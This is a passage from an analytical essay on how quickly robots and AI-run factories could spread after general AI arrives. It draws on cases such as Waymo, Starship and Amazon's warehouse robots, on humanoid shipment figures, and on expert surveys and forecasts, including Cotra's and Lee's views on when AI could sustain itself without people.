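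The argument from profit is strongest for chip factories. Lee doubts that replacing a factory's workers would make it run much faster, but Cotra points out that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC can supply. Anything that helped TSMC build more factories would therefore be valuable. The argument is weaker for the many small suppliers that chip factories depend on. Clara Collier, who interviewed Lee and Cotra, notes that companies may have less incentive to train AI for each of the suppliers' jobs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those jobs.

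An advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory, so an AI that had to wait for each finished chip before making its next change could complete only about four rounds of trial and error a year. Engineers avoid much of this delay by testing single steps and running many experiments at once, and an AI could do the same. It would also know that the machines had once made working chips, and Collins found that people persist much longer with a difficult experiment when they are confident that it can succeed.

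The thought experiment is harsher than most forecasts of an AI-led buildout, since workers wouldn't vanish when AGI arrived. The AI could watch them, question them and ask them to demonstrate a repair. Lee's case is more relevant to whether AI could survive without people than to how soon it could help them build robots.

### Does learning remote work prove enough?

Binder argues more broadly that office work also depends on know-how that is hard to put into words, so an AGI that could do nearly all remote work would already have to be good at acquiring it. Many copies could learn in parallel, and developers could then share what each had learned. Binder also suspects that text and video contain more know-how than people suppose.

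Language models provide some support for this. In 2000, Collins gave forming acceptable sentences as an example of something people do without knowing how, and wrote that this ability could be passed on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned it from recorded text.

But an AI that is able to learn something still needs the information to learn it from. A remote worker learns through a computer, from messages, documents and test results, all of which an AI can get. The feel of a correctly greased thread reaches a computer only if someone attaches a sensor that can detect it. The physicists in Glasgow were excellent learners, and they still needed to work with the apparatus.

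Binder's reply therefore shows only that an AGI could probably gain knowledge that depends on handling a machine once it had a suitable robot and time to practise. Binder says a person given the controls of an unfamiliar machine becomes passable within hours and proficient within months. If an AGI learned at the same rate, the need for practice would delay a new factory by months, not decades. The delay would be longer for work that depends on touch.

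An AGI might also practise more efficiently. In Glasgow, the physicists had spent about two and a half hours pumping air out of the chamber before each run. Their Russian visitor halved that time by accepting a weaker vacuum for all but the final measurements. An AI with good judgement about which physical tests need to be exact could save time on the others in the same way.

### Applying these cases to factories run by AI

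Three famous factories can't provide a reliable estimate of how fast AI could build new ones. All of them eventually succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often such projects fail. Willow Run also had wartime funding and a guaranteed customer.

They are more useful for identifying delays that better knowledge wouldn't remove. TSMC already knew how to make the chips and could send experienced people, yet the Arizona factory took about three and a half years from the start of construction to production. An AI that knew everything TSMC knew would have needed the same permits and faced the same lack of local suppliers, though it might have planned around them better.

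Later factories can be much faster to set up. Tesla began building its Shanghai factory in January 2019 and delivered the first Model 3s from it at the end of December. It had learned from its mistakes in California and used a simpler production line. Local officials also helped it build quickly, so know-how doesn't explain all of the improvement. Still, the time it takes to set up the first factory for a new kind of robot may be a poor guide to how long the tenth would take.

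*AI 2027* guesses at a fivefold speed-up over wartime conversion, which would cut Willow Run's 40 months to eight. On the first day, AI could have warned Ford about the holes and supplied the managers the company lacked. But to finish in eight months, Ford would also have needed the building, machine tools and aluminium much sooner.

Some of the learning can happen before a buildout begins. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the War Department had sought approval since 1927 for "educational orders", production contracts meant to give manufacturers experience with unfamiliar weapons. Surveys of factories couldn't show whether the manufacturers would be able to make these weapons. Robot companies could do something similar by running small production lines now and recording what goes wrong, so that a future AI could learn from those records as well as from textbooks.

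## How fast robots that already work have spread

Once a robot works and a factory can build it, companies still have to find buyers, keep it in repair and get permission to operate it. Waymo's driverless cars and Starship's delivery robots already work in public, and their spread gives some idea of how long this takes.

### Waymo's road to 4,000 cars

Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009. In 2015, a blind man rode through Austin, Texas, in one of them with nobody else on board. The project became the company Waymo a year later, but it didn't open a driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, in Phoenix, Arizona.

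Much of that eleven-year delay arose because the technology wasn't yet good enough. In Asterisk, Timothy Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to work out when it would reach 99.99%, which meant making a hundred times fewer mistakes. The date proved very hard to predict.

Waymo's fleet grew slowly at first, even after the cars worked. It had about 1,500 cars in May 2025. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that it had 4,000 by October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The fleet had been doubling about once a year, and the plan requires it to double every six months. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) gives an interim target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

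The fleet would take eight years to grow from 4,000 cars to a million if it kept doubling every year, or four years at the planned pace. That would put a million driverless taxis on the road roughly 10 to 14 years after the public service began, which is consistent with Lee's forecast of 10 to 20 years from a working humanoid prototype to mass use.

Several things other than driving ability have held Waymo back. It needs permission from regulators, and California didn't let it charge for driverless rides at all hours across San Francisco until August 2023. Regulation doesn't explain all of the three-year gap between Phoenix and San Francisco, because San Francisco is a harder place to drive than suburban Phoenix. Waymo also has to buy vans, fit them with computers and sensors, and hire remote staff to help cars that get stuck. It plans to spend part of a $5 billion loan on the new fleet.

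Waymo now opens new areas much more quickly than it used to. It operates in 15 American metropolitan areas and is preparing to open in another dozen (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But many of these services are still small. In September 2026 Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, and only dozens in Denver and San Antonio, according to a breakdown based on Bloomberg's figures (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

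Demand for Waymo's driverless taxis is high. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed a record 1,528,823 driverless trips in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day and roughly 24 per car each day. However, the cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove. Those miles wear out tyres and use electricity but earn nothing, so carrying people this way can be expensive even when the taxi drives well.

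### Starship's robots, six years later

Starship's delivery robot is much simpler than a driverless car. It is a six-wheeled box that carries meals and groceries along the pavement at about four miles an hour. Lee watched the robots at George Mason University in Virginia, where they started work in 2019, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years after that visit, Starship was far bigger, but most people still had no delivery robots in their neighbourhood.

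Lee doesn't think the robots needed any major breakthrough, at least in hardware. He can't say exactly why they haven't spread faster, but he suspects a combination of the engineering needed to make them more reliable and easier to repair, the cost of the people who maintain them, and low profit margins.

Low margins make repairs especially important. Suppose a robot makes ten deliveries a day and earns 50p on each after its other costs. A £100 repair would use up 20 days of earnings. If the robot broke down once a month, it would barely make a profit, even if it delivered every meal on time.

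After twelve years of development, the delivery-robot company Starship said it was close to a cost of less than £1 per delivery, according to *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor* (Stenlund, 2026). The company says this is generally cheaper than a human courier.

Starship has also had to look for better customers. It grew to more than 60 American campuses, but in June 2026 it announced that it would move its fleet of 1,200 robots to cities (King, 2026, *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*). Starship Technologies (2026) described this as a shift towards grocery chains and hot food. Campuses were an easy place for the robots to work because they have wide paths and thousands of hungry students, but they were evidently not the most profitable place.

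Delivery robots can run into legal limits and public opposition in cities. Starship has operated in Milton Keynes, a city north of London, since 2018. In July 2026 it was still waiting for new laws that could open pavements across Britain, according to Hunt's *Starship Technologies May Expand Milton Keynes Delivery Robot Service Nationwide* (2026). During a trial in Sheffield, people covered the robots in graffiti, pulled off their flags and blocked them with traffic cones. Others complained that the robots got in the way of pedestrians, according to PC Press' *Uklonjeni roboti za dostavu nakon završetka pilot-projekta* (2026). Starship says that it ended the trial as planned and that vandalism did not influence the decision.

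A smarter robot could move aside for a pushchair, which might reduce complaints. But it couldn't make Parliament pass a law sooner, and some people would presumably still object to sharing the pavement with it.

### A million warehouse robots and a few thousand humanoids

Robots have spread much further in buildings controlled by one company. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012, had about 15,000 robots in its warehouses by the end of 2014, and announced its millionth in July 2025. The number doubled about every 21 months between those two counts. Waymo's fleet has recently grown faster than that, but it started much smaller.

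Most of Amazon's robots can do only a few simple things. Many slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a person, who picks out the item. Amazon didn't have to wait for robots with good hands, because it designed the warehouse so that people did the picking. It also didn't need a city's permission to run robots inside its own warehouses.

Humanoids are far less common. Unitree said it shipped more than 5,500 in 2025. Its Chinese rival AgiBot said it had built its 5,000th robot by December 2025, but that total covers several years and includes robots on wheels. The research firm Omdia estimated that Tesla and Figure shipped only about 150 humanoids each in 2025.

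Companies' plans are much larger than their shipments. Tesla's Elon Musk had hoped to build about 5,000 humanoids in 2025. In January 2026 he said the company would convert a car line in California to make them, with an eventual goal of a million a year. Figure says its first production line has the capacity to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. 1X, which makes the household robot NEO, agreed in December 2025 to supply up to 10,000 robots between 2026 and 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, though the number they buy could be lower.

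Shipments also don't show how many robots are doing ordinary work. Humanoids have first been used in controlled places such as factories, or in narrow roles such as greeting visitors and entertaining, according to China-US Focus' *The Robot Revolution is Upon Us* (2026). Unitree's humanoids performed kung fu on Chinese television in February 2026. A robot that a university buys for research or a company rents for a show counts as a sale, but it isn't evidence that a humanoid can do ordinary work well enough to justify its cost.

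### What 96% means on a production line

In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, Google DeepMind tested Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, on live production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. 凤凰网 reports that one model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot picked the right metal brackets and packed them in order with 96% success. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is the company's most capable vision-language-action model, according to Parada (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

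*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that, according to Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, a few weeks of further training greatly improved the model's performance on the job, and little of this gain was lost on the real line. If so, adapting a robot to a new factory job may already take weeks rather than years.

The same model was much less reliable at some other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates of 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The baseline model scored only 0%, 29% and 0% on these tasks. The 96% in the title is for one job that the developers had specially prepared the robot to do.

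Suppose the line handles 1,000 parts in an eight-hour shift, the 96% applies to each part, and a worker needs three minutes to put right each failure:

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Average time between failures | Most robots one worker could look after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 96% | 40 | 12 minutes | 4 |
| 99% | 10 | 48 minutes | 16 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 8 hours | 160 |

At 96%, the robots would save some labour, but the company would still pay a quarter of a worker's wages for each robot, plus the cost of the robot. The real number of robots per worker would be lower, because two robots sometimes fail at once. The calculation also assumes that each robot detects its own mistakes. If a robot packs the wrong bracket and nobody notices, the bracket may reach a half-built car, where the mistake costs much more to fix.

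A buyer might reject this robot as too expensive, but the expense would come largely from its failures. Better control could therefore remove some delays in adoption that seem to be caused by cost or demand.

### The argument from organizational change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, more than progress in its capabilities will. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But companies, professions and governments also have to change how they work, and they do that at their own pace.

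*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses electricity as an example of slow adoption. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. To benefit fully, owners had to rearrange buildings designed around a steam engine and change how people worked in them. The essay also argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

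A car maker that bought humanoids would face similar changes. It might have to alter how suppliers pack parts, decide who is responsible when a robot hurts someone, negotiate with its union, and train people to supervise the robots. Each step needs the agreement of people who may be busy or opposed, even though none requires a scientific discovery.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who find such an obstacle and stop there. If clinical trials would slow down medicines that AI had discovered, the next question is how to make trials faster. Similarly, a government could write rules for delivery robots before they are common, and a company could design its next factory for robots. Kapoor and colleagues also think some delays are unwise, and complain that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

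Waymo's history supports only part of their argument. Until 2020 its cars mostly weren't good enough, and reorganising taxi companies wouldn't have changed that. Organisational change has mattered more since then. Amazon's warehouses fit the argument well, because the company got a lot of use out of simple robots by reorganising the work around them. Starship's slow growth seems to be due more to repairs and thin margins than to institutions.

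The argument is also weaker for companies that have no old habits to change. A robot maker that used its own robots in a new factory wouldn't have to persuade a customer or rearrange an old building. In *AI 2027*, governments create special zones for such factories and waive most regulations there. Kapoor and colleagues would probably reply that getting governments to do this is itself a large institutional change.

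### Would a generally intelligent robot spread faster?

People who expect a fast buildout can reply that these machines are a poor guide because none of them had general intelligence. Waymo's software can only drive, and Starship's robot can only make deliveries. Asterisk's other guest, Ajeya Cotra, thinks that software limits robots more than hardware does, and that the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, much of the delay would disappear once an AGI could control the robots.

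General ability would also make each robot more valuable. Suppose a robot costs $10,000 a year to own and delivers meals for two hours a day. Each hour of work then costs about $14. If the robot can also stack shelves and clean floors, and so works 16 hours a day, each hour costs less than $2. Investors would pay for far more robots at that price, and each new kind of job wouldn't need its own company to spend a decade developing a robot for it.

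An AGI could also help with repairs by noticing a worn motor early or guiding a robot that replaces it, but somebody would still have to make the spare motor. Regulation might take longer than it did for Waymo, because checking a machine that is supposed to do anything would be much harder than testing whether a car drives safely.

Starship is the best evidence against the reply. According to Lee, its robots already did their job well, so a lack of intelligence wasn't the main reason they remained uncommon. But each delivery was worth only a few pounds. A robot that could do an electrician's work would earn many times more, so its owner could afford frequent repairs.

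Lee also doubts that companies would want many humanoids. For most tasks, he says, a simpler machine can already do 90% of the work if a person carries a box of parts to it. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs this way and keep people for the rest. He would be convinced he was wrong if the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, grew rapidly.

Better software could put existing robots to work without waiting for factories to build more, and Cotra points out that thousands are already available. But Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16,000 humanoids were built in 2025. Even if each worked three shifts a day at human speed and never broke down, they could replace only about 48,000 people.

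## What forecasters and expert surveys expect

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how long AI will need people. In their interview with Asterisk, they forecast when AI will become "self-sufficient", meaning that it could run the mines, factories, power plants and robots it depends on, and keep expanding, even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

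### Why one expects ten years and the other fifty

Self-sufficiency is a much higher standard than being able to do most physical jobs, so Lee's 50 years is not a forecast of when good robots will arrive. If robots did 99% of the world's manual work but people still had to replace the robots' worn-out elbow motors, the AI would not be self-sufficient.

Lee has written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive ability within ten years, but he expects it to lack enough suitable bodies. He gives less than a 10% chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years. If "wouldn't be surprised" means a 40% chance, his forecasts roughly imply that AI that gained the cognitive ability within ten years would have less than a 25% chance (0.10/0.40) of becoming self-sufficient within another ten.

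Cotra, who thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that a robot's body was good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he worries about repair. A prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. An AI could keep fixing a thousand robots that broke every week, but it would need far more than a thousand.

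Lee's forecast seems to depend less on robots' hands than on their durability. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines "to have bigger knobs".

Cotra and Lee also disagree about what a superintelligence could invent. In one route in Cotra's forecast, AI skips ordinary robots and directs laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that biology has advantages, such as tissue that heals. But he compares the problem to building a real bird. Engineers can make excellent aircraft, but they are nowhere near making one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. He thinks a comparable technology for robots could take decades, even with very capable AI.

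Lee is less sceptical about AI that relies on people for physical work. He expects AI could in theory run a society, directing people through cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could replace those people affordably. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the jobs left for people are spread across the world, and the same worker can't free a jammed machine at a mine in Chile and connect a cable under a house in Ohio.

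### A survey of 2,778 AI researchers

Large surveys ask about less extreme events. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when this would be true of every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour. Both questions covered physical work and asked what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt.

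| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines could take over every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The survey's date for full automation of labour is 69 years later than its date for machines that outperform people at every task. The two should be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in the series, also put full automation much later, at 122 years away.

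Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differed. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

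Respondents also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and their answers don't fit that last explanation. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare, which does include a lot of physical work, came third with 56, ahead of management and the arts. The building trades weren't in the top five. These answers count against treating the 69 years as even a crude measure of how much longer AI researchers expect robotics to take.

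A small change in a question's wording can move the forecast dates by more than a decade. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by a fixed year. For machines outperforming people at every task, answers to the first version put the 50% date 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

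*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that avoided the distinction between tasks and occupations by asking about shares of paid work. Respondents at three AI conferences gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and a 50% chance that it could automate 99% within 50 years. They therefore expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%, which resembles Lee's view. But the survey didn't establish whether those last tasks were physical.

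### Forecasts about robots

Most of these respondents were AI researchers, who may know little about robot hardware such as gearboxes. Surveys rarely poll roboticists separately, but *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) asked 101 of them which occupations were at risk. A more recent survey by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, described by The Robot Report, found that 77% of technologists expected humanoids to become commonplace co-workers "over time", but that timeframe is too vague to check.

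Questions on forecasting sites are more precise. On Metaculus, the 112 forecasters who answered *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. The 19 who answered *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* expected robots to do this on their own by August 2030.

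They expect some household jobs to take much longer. The 18 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) expected a robot that can change a baby's nappy reliably and safely without help to arrive in July 2041. Another 53 people expected a reliable, general household robot in August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038. Unlike a computer's rigid parts, which stay where the robot puts them, a baby wriggles, and a mistake could injure it. These groups are small, but the 11-year difference between the computer and nappy forecasts suggests that a single date for "solving robotics" would hide large differences between jobs.

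Banks forecast how many humanoids companies will make:

- Bank of America expects shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). It also expects the parts for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000.
- JPMorgan expects the United States alone to make 300,000–400,000 by 2030 and 1.5 million by 2035, as reported by Gunn (2026), in *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*.
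- Goldman Sachs expects about 6.5 million worldwide by 2035. It tripled its forecast for 2030 in September 2026, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году*.

EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) reports that in May Elon Musk forecast at least 100 million humanoids within five years, and perhaps a billion. That is far more than the 2.4 million or so that companies would ship from 2026 to 2030 if shipments grew steadily along Bank of America's path. Companies sold 36,000 in the first half of 2026, and only 6,000 of those were full-size humanoids that did more than follow a fixed program.

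The banks' figures are closer to what factories could plausibly make. Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million humanoids for 2030 is not far below the 1.5 to 3 million that Denain and Rivière thought clearly possible if demand were almost unlimited. The bank therefore seems to assume that humanoids will become useful quite soon.

### Forecasts that assume AGI

None of these forecasts covers how long robots would take after AGI, and few others do. Grace and colleagues asked what would follow once machines outperformed people at every task, and the median respondent gave a 20% chance of a dramatic acceleration in technology within two years and 80% within 30. But "every task" includes plumbing and surgery, so robots would already be able to do physical work by then.

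The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more suitable definition of AGI. Its survey, conducted in April and May 2026, defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert's median date was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 2047.

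Subtracting the panel's AGI date from a forecast that includes physical work doesn't give a sensible estimate of the delay between AGI and capable robots. With Grace and colleagues' date for every task, 2047, robots would match people three years before AGI, and with their date for every occupation, 2116, they would do so 66 years after it. The surveys polled different people at different times, and the wording of the questions changes the answers by more than the delay being measured.

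A useful survey would ask how long after general AI people expect capable robots to arrive. For example, it could ask them to assume that AI meets the panel's definition in 2030, and then to estimate when a robot will first do most of an electrician's work at an electrician's speed and when companies will have built ten million such robots. Asking separately about existing robot bodies and new ones would also show how much of the delay people expect better control to remove.

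### Who has been right so far

Brooks has reviewed his own technology predictions every January since 2019. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also checks 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017 about self-driving cars. None of the 18 forecasts due by the end of 2025 had come true. Executives have missed newer targets too. In October 2025, for example, Musk said Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he was promising to double the fleet, which had started at 30.

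Executives tend to promise too much because optimistic dates attract investors. Their record is a good reason to discount Musk's forecast of 100 million humanoids, but a much weaker reason to discount Cotra's forecast, since she isn't selling robots.

Brooks's record is good, but his scoring favours caution. He often predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and such a prediction counts as correct whether the event comes a year or a century later. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he scored two of these early, judging that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, or carry parcels from a van into a house, before 2028. He has also made riskier predictions, saying that dexterous robot hands will be generally available between 2030 and 2040, and that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond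 2036. Cotra expects that AI will probably be able to manage without people by that year.

Brooks's clearest miss was his overly pessimistic prediction about driverless taxis. He expected a service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points no earlier than 2032, but Waymo had something very similar in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks hesitates to count it because remote staff sometimes help the cars. That help affects Waymo's costs, but someone who had planned a taxi business around the 2032 date would still have been badly wrong.

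Surveyed experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would progress at cognitive work. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27. OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, about 24 years ahead of that estimate. Respondents had expected AI to be able to wire a house first, and that forecast still has 14 years to run.

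If AI keeps gaining cognitive abilities sooner than forecast, while forecasts for physical work prove roughly right, AGI will arrive earlier than experts expect and the wait for robots afterwards will be longer. But Holson's shortened estimate for home robots suggests that some roboticists have also been too pessimistic.

### Forecasting something that has never happened

Brooks bases his caution on history. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Widespread use then typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware, and reshaping the economy takes over 50 years. When a reader asked whether AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology in his examples.

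This is a fair warning about hype, but people did the research in all of his examples. AI systems doing the research might shorten the first 10 to 20 years much more than the later stages. Experts have no past technology from which to estimate by how much, and no earlier attempts at the same forecast to learn from.

Cotra and Lee each identify evidence that would change their minds. Cotra wants to know why robots lack good hands, and whether someone could build a great one for $100 million. It would count against her forecast more if nobody knows how to build one than if such a hand isn't profitable yet. She would also expect a later date if general-purpose robot control stopped improving, which it hasn't so far. Lee would watch the cost of humanoids and how often they need repair.

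If specialised machines took over more and more of the work of making chips and generating power while humanoids stayed rare, Cotra would see progress towards self-sufficient AI, but Lee would see a sign that people were still essential. To find out who is right, Cotra proposes counting how many people the AI industry depends on, including its suppliers, and tracking the number over time. She guesses it is now in the tens of millions.
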